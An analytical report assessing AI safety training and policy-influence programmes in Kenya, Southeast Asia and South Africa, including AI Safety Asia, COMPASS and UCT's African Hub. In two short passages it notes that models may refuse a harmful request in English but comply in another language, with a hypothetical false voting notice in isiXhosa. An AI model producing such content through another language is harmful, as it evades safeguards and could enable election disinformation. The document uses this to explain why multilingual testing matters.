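Philip Thigo represents Kenya in international AI safety talks. President William Ruto appointed him special envoy on technology in March 2024, and that November he attended the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* that the members discussed the risks of AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and a shared scientific basis for assessing risks from advanced systems.

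Countries could join the network without a safety institute. *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024), a Kenya Daily Monitor blog post, describes the members as institutes and "government mandated offices". Kenya seems to have joined through the envoy. There is no public evidence that it had an AI safety institute, a budget for one or permanent testing staff. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Mabonga's report on the meeting for the state news agency, mentions none of these.

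Thigo's later remarks suggest that little had changed and that he probably did not head a working test laboratory. In February 2026 he said that African scientists still needed access to models and the capacity to evaluate them, and that his colleagues in the public sector mostly thought AI meant ChatGPT.

Kenya has nevertheless contributed to a joint exercise, led by Singapore's institute, in which several members tested two freely downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Such tests matter because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language. They require people who can translate the requests and judge the answers, and a country can supply these people without a permanent laboratory. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety"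 and puts more weight on testing, the part of the work Kenya is least equipped to do.

Opoku takes a much more favourable view in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. He calls Kenya's approach "a masterclass" in positioning and treats its place among the founding members as a model for other African countries. He also credits Kenya with championing a UN resolution. The resolution is probably better evidence of influence than membership of the network. A resolution has a text and known sponsors, so one can find out what Kenya proposed and what other countries accepted, whereas for the network one can mostly find out only that Kenya attended.

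Accounts of the network also disagree on whether Kenya is its only founding member from the Global South or shares that position with Singapore. The answer depends on how the Global South is defined. ILINA's 2025 fellowship document excludes China and the "Asian Tigers", a group of Asian economies, including Singapore, that grew rich quickly. That leaves Kenya as the only one. But Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, so a definition based on membership of that bloc would include both countries. Singapore could also qualify under the definition of the Global Majority that Okolo and Raji use. The choice makes a practical difference because Singapore runs and leads tests, whereas Kenya, the region's only founding member if Singapore is excluded, had no institute.

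### Looking for ILINA in Kenya's AI strategy

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) came out four months after the network's launch. Its central aim is to make Kenya the leading African centre for developing AI models. The government also promises safeguards, and the introduction gives automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as examples of misuse. These are all present-day problems, whereas ILINA's research questions that year were mostly about catastrophes.

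In the acknowledgements, John Tanui, the senior civil servant for the digital economy, thanks a national working group and a steering committee. He also thanks foreign supporters by name: the German development ministry, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international organisation, led the interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings. Tanui thanks academic institutions and civil society only as groups, so someone from ILINA could have taken part without being named.

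Taking part in a town hall would not by itself show that ILINA influenced the strategy. Showing that would require a dated submission, a draft from before it and a final text that adopts its point, and no such documents are known. ILINA also made guidance for African policymakers a separate research area only for its 2026 fellows, a year after the strategy came out.

The list of supporters weakens the objection to foreign funding, which ILINA faces, as do the groups in Buenos Aires. An American organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, handles ILINA's money, but ILINA's funding is unlikely to look strange to a Kenyan official. The government accepted foreign help with the strategy itself, and the International Science Council found that most Kenyan AI research depends on foreign grants and multinational companies.

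The next important decision is the national AI policy, which the government promised in the strategy. *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy* (Waweru, 2025) reported that the Kenya ICT Action Network, a local policy group, had signed an agreement to develop the policy with two companies, MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems. The headline describes Kenya as a partner, but none of the three signatories Waweru names is a ministry, and the agreement does not guarantee that the government will adopt the resulting policy.

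Kenya's AI policy was not yet final in September 2026. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a meeting at Daystar University where policymakers and researchers heard the main findings of the *International AI Safety Report*. This suggests that at least some people close to the policy are interested in risks from the most capable models. A published comment on the draft would be ILINA's best chance of a traceable effect, because anyone could compare the comment with the final wording.

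### The envoy on ILINA's panel

The best-documented contact between ILINA and the government was a discussion on safe AI in Africa that ILINA and AI Safety South Africa held on 20 February 2026. Thigo was one of the speakers, and Michelle Malonza of ILINA moderated part of it. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) has an automatic transcript, which misspells ILINA as "Elena".

Thigo said that Africa lacked people who could work on AI policy and told the organisers that "what you guys are doing is important". But the organisers had invited him and asked the questions, so he was not consulting them.

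He was the Kenyan official most involved in AI safety, and he also disagreed with the main premise of ILINA's 2025 research. A year earlier, ILINA had asked how to make governments more concerned about existential risk. He said it was important for a few scientists to study models that escape control, but he considered the idea close to science fiction: "the chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on". He thought Africans should redefine existential risk to mean threats to democracy and social harmony, which are likely and get less attention.

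ILINA's researchers could reply that Thigo misunderstood the argument. The argument in the 2023 paper on "apparent bystanders" does not depend on Africa having a nuclear button, since a system that escapes control elsewhere could harm people everywhere. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how much time a Kenyan official should spend on a danger that Kenya can do little to prevent. Thigo's priorities are easier to defend by pointing to Kenya's limited influence than by calling the danger fictional.

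On other points Thigo sounded much like Chege. He listed dependence on foreign systems first among the outcomes he wanted to avoid, and he wanted scientists to have access to models. These similarities are weak evidence that ILINA influenced him, because many people hold the same views, including officials in Brazil, and he did not mention Chege or her essay. The evidence would be stronger if he had said where his ideas came from or repeated a distinctive phrase or figure.

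Okolo, who was by then an AI policy specialist at a UN office, was also on the panel and said that some of her remarks were personal. She recalled talking to a researcher, apparently from ILINA, about a database of harm done by AI in Africa. When she searches existing databases for "Africa", she gets results about African Americans. Some African universities had used AI to mark exams, and students had trouble contesting their grades, but such cases are hard to find outside the countries concerned. A database built by ILINA would be useful to both sides of the disagreement about risk, and a regulator who used it would probably cite it.

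### Attending the UN's talks in Geneva

Similar questions arise at the United Nations, where civil society groups can attend government-led talks. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a regular forum for all countries, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, set up a fellowship to support civil society experts from the Global South who wanted to take part. In the foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship*, the organisers argue that a few countries and their companies have shaped most existing rules, and that the Dialogue can reflect everyone's priorities only if civil society participates effectively.

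The fellowship covered the cost of a week in Switzerland, which a small organisation in Nairobi or Lima may not be able to afford. The Dialogue took place alongside two other UN-related meetings on technology, so fellows could meet many delegates on one trip. The foundation wants the fellowship to continue until the second session, in New York in May 2027. That would give fellows ten months to follow up conversations with diplomats, which people who visit for only two days usually cannot do.

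The fellows had no documented effect on the outcome in Geneva. This is weak evidence that they had none, because diplomats often pick up ideas in informal conversations without saying where they got them. But the foundation would need more than a list of participants to show that the money changed anything.

People can also contribute without travelling. The UN invited written submissions, and the African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* followed consultations with several experts and institutions working in Africa. A written submission is cheaper than a delegation and leaves a dated text to compare with later documents, but delegates can ignore it more easily than they can ignore someone in the same room.

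At the February roundtable, Okolo said she believed the UN's new scientific panel on AI had eight African members, more than she had expected. She was pleased, but added that inclusion sometimes does not lead to change. The New York session will be a better test of the Böll fellowship if the fellows publish their proposals beforehand, so that others can check which proposals governments take up.

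## AI Safety Asia: training officials who already hold government posts

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-profit founded in 2024, trains junior researchers and government staff in AI safety and governance. Most participants in the programmes described so far had to find a relevant job after their training, whereas officials on AISA's course already have one. AISA began in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to set up a regional AI safety network, the sort of decision AISA hopes to influence. The network seems to have been Malaysia's project from the start, and there is no known link between it and AISA's course or research, although AISA knew officials in several of the governments involved.

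### Why train people who already have the job?

In its Manifund appeal for a proposed course called COMPASS, the Techplomacy Foundation, a small non-profit, argues for training officials. Students who finish a fellowship still need years to find jobs, build credibility and learn how a bureaucracy works. Civil servants in the Global South already write procurement contracts, advise ministers and negotiate at the UN, but most have no structured training in AI.

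Officials skip one of the five steps because they already hold a relevant role. If half get through each remaining step, about 12 in 100 change a decision, twice the figure for students. If only one in ten gets through each step, the expected number is 0.1 in 100. A government post is an advantage, but it doesn't help much if nobody asks for the official's advice or uses it.

Officials have less time than students. The foundation estimates that COMPASS would take six to eight hours a week, but the reading and live sessions it describes add up to seven to nine. The live session alone lasts four or five hours every weekend for ten weeks, which is a lot for someone with a full-time job.

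Officials also change posts. If one in five moved each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about half would have left their original post within three years. The real rate surely varies between countries. Some of those who move will be promoted within the same field and become more useful, while others will go to an unrelated department, such as fisheries, and never work on AI again.

A more serious objection is that an official's superiors decide what the official works on. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by AISA and the Brookings Institution, found that Southeast Asian governments tend to handle AI as part of their plans for the digital economy. Safety "takes a backseat" because staff are few and the economic benefits seem more certain than the risks. A trained official can point out a neglected danger, but a minister who wants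 more data centres may not let anyone spend time on it.

One way to deal with this is to involve the officials' superiors before the training starts. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, runs the *AI SIP Fellowship* for Indonesian civil servants. Applicants must bring a clearly defined problem and have their ministry's full support, both during the fellowship and for carrying out the results when they return. The fellowship is about science management and data, so only its entry rules are relevant here. These rules make it less likely that a good proposal is shelved, but they also favour proposals that the ministry already liked and might have carried out anyway.

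### Twelve weeks, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia

AISA's pilot course, AISA Scholars, is a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's online directory entry *AISA Governance Academy* (2025). Participants are meant to learn how to do AI policy research, manage the main risks and make informed decisions about governance. They also get contacts in the field.

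The seniority of these participants is not entirely clear. The directory entry describes AISA's wider training programme as serving "mid-senior level civil servants" as well as promising researchers, but the pilot is for "junior researchers and government staff". A director can decide whether a paragraph drafted by a junior official stays in a national strategy. Directors also need a different course from junior officials, since they have less time to read and more use for contacts in other ministries.

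Putting researchers and officials in one class could work well because researchers have time to write, and officials can tell them which proposals their ministries could carry out. An official who needs help a year later would also know whom to call.

The Philippines and Indonesia are sensible places to start. In July 2025, AISA's own database listed 23 AI-related policy documents for the Philippines and 18 for Indonesia, compared with 45 for Singapore. These counts are only a rough guide because they include regional documents and some unrelated to safety, but they suggest that both governments had started writing AI policy and still had much to decide.

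The Philippines and Indonesia would need somewhat different material. Chua and colleagues write that the Philippine government is worried about jobs, because much of the country's employment is in outsourced office work that AI might replace. Indonesia, they note, lacks good, standardised statistics for making policy. A course that covered only loss of control over frontier models would give participants little to tell their superiors about either problem.

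The directory entry dates from May 2025, which was too early for results. It also doesn't describe how AISA selected participants, what exercises they did or what they had to complete. The entry therefore doesn't show whether the pilot was selective or demanding, or how many people finished it.

Job placements can't measure success for the officials, who already hold government posts, so AISA would need to record what each official was working on before the course and whether a ministry used anything they wrote in the following year or two. For the junior researchers, a move into government would be a useful sign of success.

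### Roundtables and a report with Brookings

AISA's roundtables reached many more people than a course could. AISA held six between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 30 panellists and more than 1,000 participants. An average roundtable had about 170 participants and perhaps five or six panellists, so most people must have come to listen. The roundtables included people from all ten countries then in ASEAN and from Timor-Leste, which was about to join.

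Chua and colleagues drew on the discussions and their own research for the report published in August 2025. Okolo, whose Brookings project also published ILINA's work, is one of the three authors. The listed contributors include serving officials from Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore and Timor-Leste. Lee Wan Sie, the Singaporean official, was in charge of AI governance and safety at the government's media and communications authority.

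These are useful contacts, and neither Condor Camp nor the hackathons had anything comparable. But AISA was asking the officials for their views, which is the reverse of the third step. ILINA did the same when it invited Kenya's technology envoy to its panel. A ministry asking AISA or one of its graduates to comment on a draft would be better evidence.

The report makes ten recommendations, four for ASEAN up to 2028 and six for national governments up to 2030. ASEAN should make its members' approaches compatible without requiring identical rules, and cooperate more on training, research and catastrophic risks. Governments should carry out their existing policies, collect better data, address the risks of frontier AI and simplify their procedures.

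Chua and colleagues define AI safety broadly and emphasize whether institutions are ready to manage risk. Their report covers both catastrophic risks and societal ones, such as job losses and misinformation. Officials may accept this broad approach more easily than the narrower agenda that Kenya's envoy found close to science fiction.

However, the influence of recommendations this general is hard to trace. A government that improves its data collection in 2027 could have got the idea from almost anywhere. If a ministry adopted a specific proposal, such as a form for reporting AI incidents across borders, its source would be much easier to identify.

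### Rehearsing an AI crisis

In 2026 AISA turned to how governments should respond to an emergency involving AI. At the India AI Impact Summit on 17 February, it held a session on "AI crisis diplomacy" with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The speakers included Lee, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The next day AISA helped host a launch reception for the second *International AI Safety Report*.

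The speakers discussed three scenarios. In the first, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show it is false. In the second, a cyberattack that uses AI spreads from country to country. In the last, an autonomous system operates infrastructure in one country, is hosted in another and affects a third, so no single ministry is clearly responsible.

In its press release on the summit, AI Safety Asia (2026) argues that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis, as they do in pandemics and over cybersecurity, but lack working contacts between the people in each country who evaluate AI systems. Joint tests of models would help because regulators who have worked together are more likely to phone one another to check a claim before a dispute escalates.

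This is a good argument for training serving officials, since students don't yet work in a ministry, and for training officials from several countries together. But the contact is between individuals, so it can be lost when one of them changes posts. To maintain it, the two ministries would each need a named office for the contact, and they would need to hold a regular exercise together.

AISA had already planned a project more practical than a conference session. The Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) says the project uses AI to model disruptions such as widespread job losses or an accident with a misaligned system. Leaders would then attend workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks" together. The forum describes only a plan, with no results yet. The fourth step would be for a ministry to adopt one of these playbooks, and the fifth would be for it to then change who must inform whom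 in an emergency.

### What "engaged" means

AI Safety Asia claims to have "engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals across 16 Asian countries" since 2024. It does not define "engaged", which could cover a graduate of the 12-week course, a panellist, someone who listened to one roundtable or a guest at the reception in India.

The roundtables alone had more than 1,000 participants by March 2025. If AISA's total includes them, they make up about half of it, and most of them probably did no more than attend. Some people may also have been counted more than once across the six events, so the number of individuals could be far lower than 1,000. AISA has expanded beyond Southeast Asia, since at most 11 of the 16 countries can be in that region.

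A class of 30, which is a plausible size, would be 1.5 per cent of 2,000, so the total could double even if no more officials completed the course.

In discussing crises, AISA argues in its press release that trusted networks depend on "repeat engagement". By that reasoning, the number of officials who came back would be a better measure than the number who ever came. Lee, for example, contributed to the 2025 report and returned as a speaker in 2026. But she was already responsible for AI safety in the region's best-resourced government, so AISA can't claim to have brought her into the field.

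### COMPASS and its memo

COMPASS would train only serving officials, from Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America. The Techplomacy Foundation wants people with five to 15 years in government who work on technology policy, AI adoption or procurement. It would favour applicants from countries that are writing an AI strategy and from fragile states. The ten-week course would be entirely online, with two groups of 30 in the first year.

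| Budget item | Amount | Per official |
|---|---|---|
| Director, coordinator and support for volunteers | $74,000 | $1,233 |
| Course materials, mentors and speakers | $25,500 | $425 |
| Platforms, outreach, translation and evaluation | $4,500 | $75 |
| Reserve | $5,200 | $87 |
| **Total for 60 officials** | **$109,200** | **$1,820** |

A smaller version with one group of 30 would cost $42,000, or $1,400 a place. A place in either version costs less than a week at Condor's South African camp, mainly because nobody travels and governments keep paying the officials' salaries.

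Participants would study how AI systems work and where they fail, so they can question a supplier's claims. They would also learn what the EU's AI Act, the African Union's strategy and other frameworks require of someone running a tender or drafting a law. Most of this concerns AI that governments buy and use. The course's full name includes "AI Safety", but the foundation does not mention catastrophic risk in its plan.

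The most promising part of the design is a required "Governance Action Memo", in which each official applies the course to a real problem in their own institution. For example, an official in a health ministry might propose requiring suppliers of diagnostic software to disclose how well it works in each local language. Anyone could then compare the memo with the ministry's previous and next tenders to see whether the condition was added, which a certificate alone would not allow.

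However, unlike CSIRO, the foundation does not ask for the ministry's support in advance, and a superior could ignore the memo. The foundation expects that some participants will "hit bureaucratic walls" and plans to deal with this in the ninth week. It has also budgeted very little for finding out what happens to the memos. The $75 per official has to cover online platforms, recruitment and translation as well as evaluation.

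COMPASS had not run when the foundation published its appeal, which describes the first group as still to come and lists no graduates. The foundation writes that "year one is funded regardless", although the appeal asks for the first year's budget. It describes its current funding as its own money. If COMPASS runs, following up on its 60 memos after a year would give better evidence on training officials than anything AISA's course has provided so far.

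### Training on a mass scale

A programme can also try to reach almost everyone in government. The company Apolitical launched the Government AI Campus in July 2023 with support from Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation. Apolitical hopes to prepare a million public servants for AI. The Campus offers four free online courses, some material in 11 languages, public events and a six-minute test of how ready an official or organisation is to use AI.

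Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) gives a headline figure of 100,000 public servants, which, according to a footnote, includes everyone who visited the site and used the Campus's content. More than 62,000 people had enrolled in a course, about 9,000 had attended an event, and 4,000 had taken the readiness test. Learners rated their likelihood of recommending the courses at 8.6 out of ten.

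The United Arab Emirates made the introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees. Two months after the launch, 50.5 per cent of those enrolled had finished. If all 54,000 were enrolled, that is about 27,000 people, far more than all the other programmes in this comparison combined. It is unclear whether the Campus's 62,000 learners include these employees. If they do, most of the learners may be employees of one government who were required to take the course.

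Apolitical also surveyed officials in July 2025 about their use of AI. Of the roughly 300 who answered, 82 per cent were using generative AI at work, but only 51 per cent had received guidance and 25 per cent had received training. All were from Apolitical's own community, so they are probably more interested in AI than most officials. Still, the gap between use and training is large, and training can reduce the risk that officials paste confidential files into a chatbot.

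This is the main way the Campus deals with safety. The courses cover the risks of AI in public services, and one covers regulation, but they emphasise using AI more and using it well. Of about 9,100 event registrations that Apolitical lists by topic, 79 per cent were for sessions on using AI tools, working faster with AI or writing better prompts, and 9 per cent were for a session on regulation.

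Apolitical also credits the Campus with changing officials' views and behaviour, and the individual stories give this some support. A data specialist in the Emirates became more confident about explaining AI, and a Belgian manager's colleagues started bringing him ideas. Enrolment figures and learner satisfaction can't show how much officials would have learned without the Campus, which is why researchers in other policy fields have run controlled trials of training for officials.

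The Campus is most useful to AI safety for reaching people. A ministry could add an hour on reporting AI incidents to a compulsory course and reach thousands of staff at little extra cost. But the ministry would still need a few people who know the subject well enough to act on the reports.

### Who created the ASEAN AI Safety Network?

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders met in Kuala Lumpur and adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The declaration opens with a shared interest in AI's "significant potential" and in reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network will support two existing groups, a meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance led by Singapore. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is meant to bring together expertise, guide policy and work with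 universities, companies and civil society.

The dates make AISA an unlikely source of the idea.

| Date | AISA | The network |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Roundtables begin | |
| January 2025 | | ASEAN's digital ministers endorse the project in Bangkok |
| March 2025 | Roundtables end | |
| May 2025 | Directory lists the 12-week pilot | |
| August 2025 | Report with Brookings appears | ASEAN's secretary-general expects the network by early 2026 |
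| October 2025 | | Leaders adopt the declaration |
| January 2026 | | Malaysia announces a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur |
| February 2026 | Session on AI crises in India | |
| July 2026 | | Secretary-general expects the network within the year |

*Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), published by the government agency MyDIGITAL, has the fullest account of how the network came about. After the ministers endorsed the project, Malaysia's Ministry of Digital worked through a technology policy centre hosted by MyDIGITAL to lead a feasibility study and consult the other members. The account names no individual drafters, but Malaysia ran the process that produced the declaration.

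The report with Brookings appeared seven months after the ministers' endorsement, so it can't have prompted the project. It could have affected the wording in the two months before the summit. Both the report and the plans for the network mention training, research and cooperation, but almost any regional body would have these aims. As with ILINA and Kenya's AI strategy, showing any influence would require comparing drafts.

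The roundtables are a better candidate, since they began four months before the endorsement and Malaysia was represented. A Malaysian official could have picked up an idea there. But the report lists no contributors from the Ministry of Digital or MyDIGITAL, and MyDIGITAL's account does not mention AISA.

AISA's course is the least likely route. It started with the Philippines and Indonesia, and the known description of the pilot dates from four months after the endorsement. A graduate might have helped one of those governments reply to Malaysia's consultation, and a copy of the reply would show whether one did.

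Another outside organisation, the World Economic Forum, was much closer to the work. The policy centre that led the study belongs to a network the Forum runs, and the Forum also organised a summit with the ministry that promoted the new body. These ties make the Forum the first place to look for outside influence on the declaration, though they don't show that it had any.

### Malaysia's year in the chair

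Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the network one of its priority economic projects. The chair has considerable influence over what the leaders discuss, and wants something to announce at the summit. Malaysia also had its own reasons for choosing AI. The head of MyDIGITAL hopes the network will give members a "better voice on the global stage" (Gonzalez, *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*). Malaysia also wants to become an "AI Nation" by 2030, and hosting a permanent secretariat fits that ambition.

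The network also continued work that ASEAN had already begun. ASEAN members adopted a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024, and an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI followed in 2025. Singapore was already in the international network of AI safety institutes, so the idea of a regional version was unsurprising. Malaysia's chairmanship and these earlier plans are enough to explain the declaration without AISA, though AISA could still have influenced the details.

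The actions of later chairs support this explanation. The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, and the leaders' AI declaration that November was mainly about helping small businesses adopt the technology (Asianet Newsable, *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*). It also encourages voluntary governance frameworks and human oversight. Singapore, the next chair, plans to keep promoting AI adoption, according to Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*.

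The Philippines was one of the first two countries for AISA's course, so its year chairing ASEAN gave graduates there a rare chance to influence the bloc. The choice of subject is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because junior staff do not set a summit's agenda. It illustrates well how much superiors limit what officials can do with the training.

The network has been slow to start. In October 2025, The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that the Kuala Lumpur office would open in early 2026. Malaysia was to present a detailed plan to the digital ministers in January, with a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the ministers endorsed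 the declaration at their January meeting, but it is not clear whether they approved the plan.

By July the network still did not formally exist. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026), ASEAN's secretary-general, promised that it would be "formally established within this year". A year earlier he had expected it by early 2026. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* mentions a new partnership between Japan and ASEAN on threats from AI at the November summit, but that is separate from the network. The network is not known to have produced any model test, training course or technical guide so far.

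The delay gives AISA an opportunity. A new secretariat needs staff, a work programme and contacts in each ministry, and few people in the region have trained for this work. It would be easy to check whether a graduate of AISA's course had taken a post there, or whether the governing council had adopted one of AISA's crisis playbooks.

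## The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security: a university centre paid for by aid agencies

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security plans to teach AI safety through university degrees, which can continue for years once a department has adopted them. The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a 13-person research organisation, launched the hub on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). So far, only one of its research projects is known to have started. South Africa's draft AI policy was the obvious document for the hub to influence, but the government withdrew it 16 days after publication.

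Jonathan Shock of UCT and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive, lead the hub. The money comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, and from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). IDRC describes the hub as the twelfth laboratory in AI4D, a network the two funders support at African public universities, and the first laboratory in the network to focus on policy and governance.

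### A grant of unknown size

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions a "multi-year grant" but gives neither the amount nor the end date, and the funders are not known to have published either. IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network* records a grant of 1,697,000 Canadian dollars over four years to the same university for research on AI and jobs. If the hub received a similar sum, it would have roughly US$300,000 a year, more than twice what the Buenos Aires hub and AISAR are known to have received in total.

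Aid agencies also have an advantage over the philanthropists who fund most programmes in this comparison, because the agencies already work with African ministries, as they did on Kenya's AI strategy. But the funding is still foreign, and a change of government in London or Ottawa could end it.

### What the hub plans and what it has begun

The UCT AI Initiative, the university group that leads the hub, lists two courses at honours level, the year of study after a South African bachelor's degree. One is an interdisciplinary course on AI safety, peace and security in Africa, and the other is a mathematics course on technical safety. The hub also plans workshops on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail), a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers, fellowships with international mentors, and quarterly hackathons.

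The list doesn't show how these parts fit together, but here is an invented example of how they could. In a workshop, an honours student finds that a model refuses to write a false voting notice in English but writes one in isiXhosa. A doctoral student turns this into a test that anyone can repeat in ten languages. An official who has taken the diplomacy course then proposes the test to other governments. Few other programmes have students, researchers and officials close enough together to do this, but it would work only if the workshops, research posts and diplomacy course ran at about the same time.

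UCT AI Initiative describes all of these activities as planned. It also gives the figures "15 Honours | 4 Masters | 1 PhD" without saying whether these are places or enrolled students. The Global Center describes only one hub research project as under way, on the harm AI does to women and girls, such as fake intimate images. Its researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to classify these harms and build a register of them, mainly in South Africa and India. Such a register would partly meet the need for African cases that Okolo described.

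According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the research and contacts from that fellowship, which is also in Cape Town, are supposed to inform the hub's agenda.

### Three targets

The UCT AI Initiative has published three measurable targets for the hub: at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and "tangible influence on policy processes" in at least two African countries. It has not published a date for meeting them.

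The publications should be easy to produce, since the Global Center alone counted more than 45 in its last reporting year. The main risk is that the partners relabel work they would have done anyway, so a convincing list would include only projects that began after the launch and acknowledge the hub's grant. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* should not count because it came out the month before the launch, although the annual report presents it alongside the hub.

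The target for the number of researchers is also low. If the figures for honours, master's and doctoral students are places, filling them would produce exactly 20 people, though probably not from seven countries. A single online session could meet both parts of the target. In September 2025, the Global Center trained about 150 researchers from many countries to collect data for its Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of national policies. To show that it had trained people more than briefly, the hub would need to publish how many finished, how long they studied, where they lived and what work they did a year later.

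The policy target is harder to meet but also vaguer. A researcher who spoke at consultations in Pretoria and Accra could claim to have influenced two policy "processes", although speaking at a consultation is only the third of the five steps. To claim the fifth, the researcher would need dated advice and a comparison of drafts in each country, as with Kenya's AI strategy. It would also help if an official confirmed why the draft changed, since several organisations often recommend the same thing.

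### Training, advice and changed policy at the Global Center

The Global Center's annual report covers far more than the hub, and its evidence is strongest for training. In 2025 and early 2026, the centre and three South African universities ran certificate courses on human rights, ethics and policy, and the economics of AI. The centre says its courses and training programmes trained more than 150 people. A free online course planned for 200 people attracted more than 1,000 registrations, but the report doesn't give the number who finished. None of these is one of the hub's planned degree courses in AI safety.

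The centre's most policy-relevant training was for South Africa's Information Regulator, which enforces the country's data protection law. In July 2025, the centre published a training playbook for data protection authorities, with the regulator as its pilot. Participants already had the power to investigate companies, so an enforcement decision that used the playbook's method would be good evidence of influence. However, Google commissioned the centre's work on training these authorities, which oversee how companies such as Google use personal data. Regulators should know who paid for the playbook, although the funding does not show that it favours Google.

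The centre also gives a lot of advice, and it has better access to governments than most training programmes do. It runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, who held a closed discussion on AI regulation and safety at the India summit in February 2026.

The Hub's headline figure of 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic positions matches the number described in the report, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Eight are university positions, including five honorary lectureships at UCT. The other eight are with bodies such as the UN Development Programme, the World Economic Forum and a professional society for computing. These may be valuable, but none of the 16 is on a national government's committee.

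Two of the university appointments are relevant to the worry that senior people leave. Adams became executive director of a research centre at Cambridge in January 2026, and Fola Adeleke, the Global Center's executive director, took a post at a Canadian university in August 2025. Both still lead the Global Center, but they presumably have less time for it.

There is much less evidence that the centre has changed policy. It reports that the governments of New Zealand and Australia, among others, have cited its Global Index. A citation suggests that officials used the work, which is the fourth step, but they may have used it only as background. The report's accounts of policy influence and appointments do not identify any law, clause or government decision that changed because of the centre.

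### From the Global Center to South Africa's draft policy

The most specific claim is in the annual report, where Adeleke writes that the centre will "keep working closely" with the South African government on its national AI strategy. He also announces a series of events with Google on priorities for the national AI policy. He doesn't name any submissions, officials or policy clauses.

The obvious document to check for the hub's influence is the Draft National AI Policy, which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published on 10 April 2026. According to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026), the department based the draft on a framework from August 2024, more than a year before the hub opened. That framework already had a provisional section on safety and security, which called for strong cybersecurity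 for AI systems and for ways to identify and reduce their risks. General wording on safety in the 2026 draft would therefore be weak evidence of the hub's influence. Even an acknowledgement of the Global Center would show only that the department had consulted it.

The draft was also early. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department as calling it "a work-in-progress" and expecting to need extensive consultation with outside experts. The public had until 10 June to comment.

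The department never finished that consultation. News24, a South African news site, found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). No one had noticed the fictitious sources when the Cabinet approved the draft for comment a month earlier. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (statement reproduced in Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All* (2026)).

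In late May the department told a parliamentary committee that a seven-member panel would review the draft, that the Cabinet should receive a new version by November and that the public would see it in January 2027. Two officials were on precautionary suspension, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and it took formal effect on 12 June (ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

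The timetable has since slipped again. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the public will not see the new draft until the Cabinet approves it for comment, in March 2027 at the earliest. The government had originally planned to have a final policy by about then.

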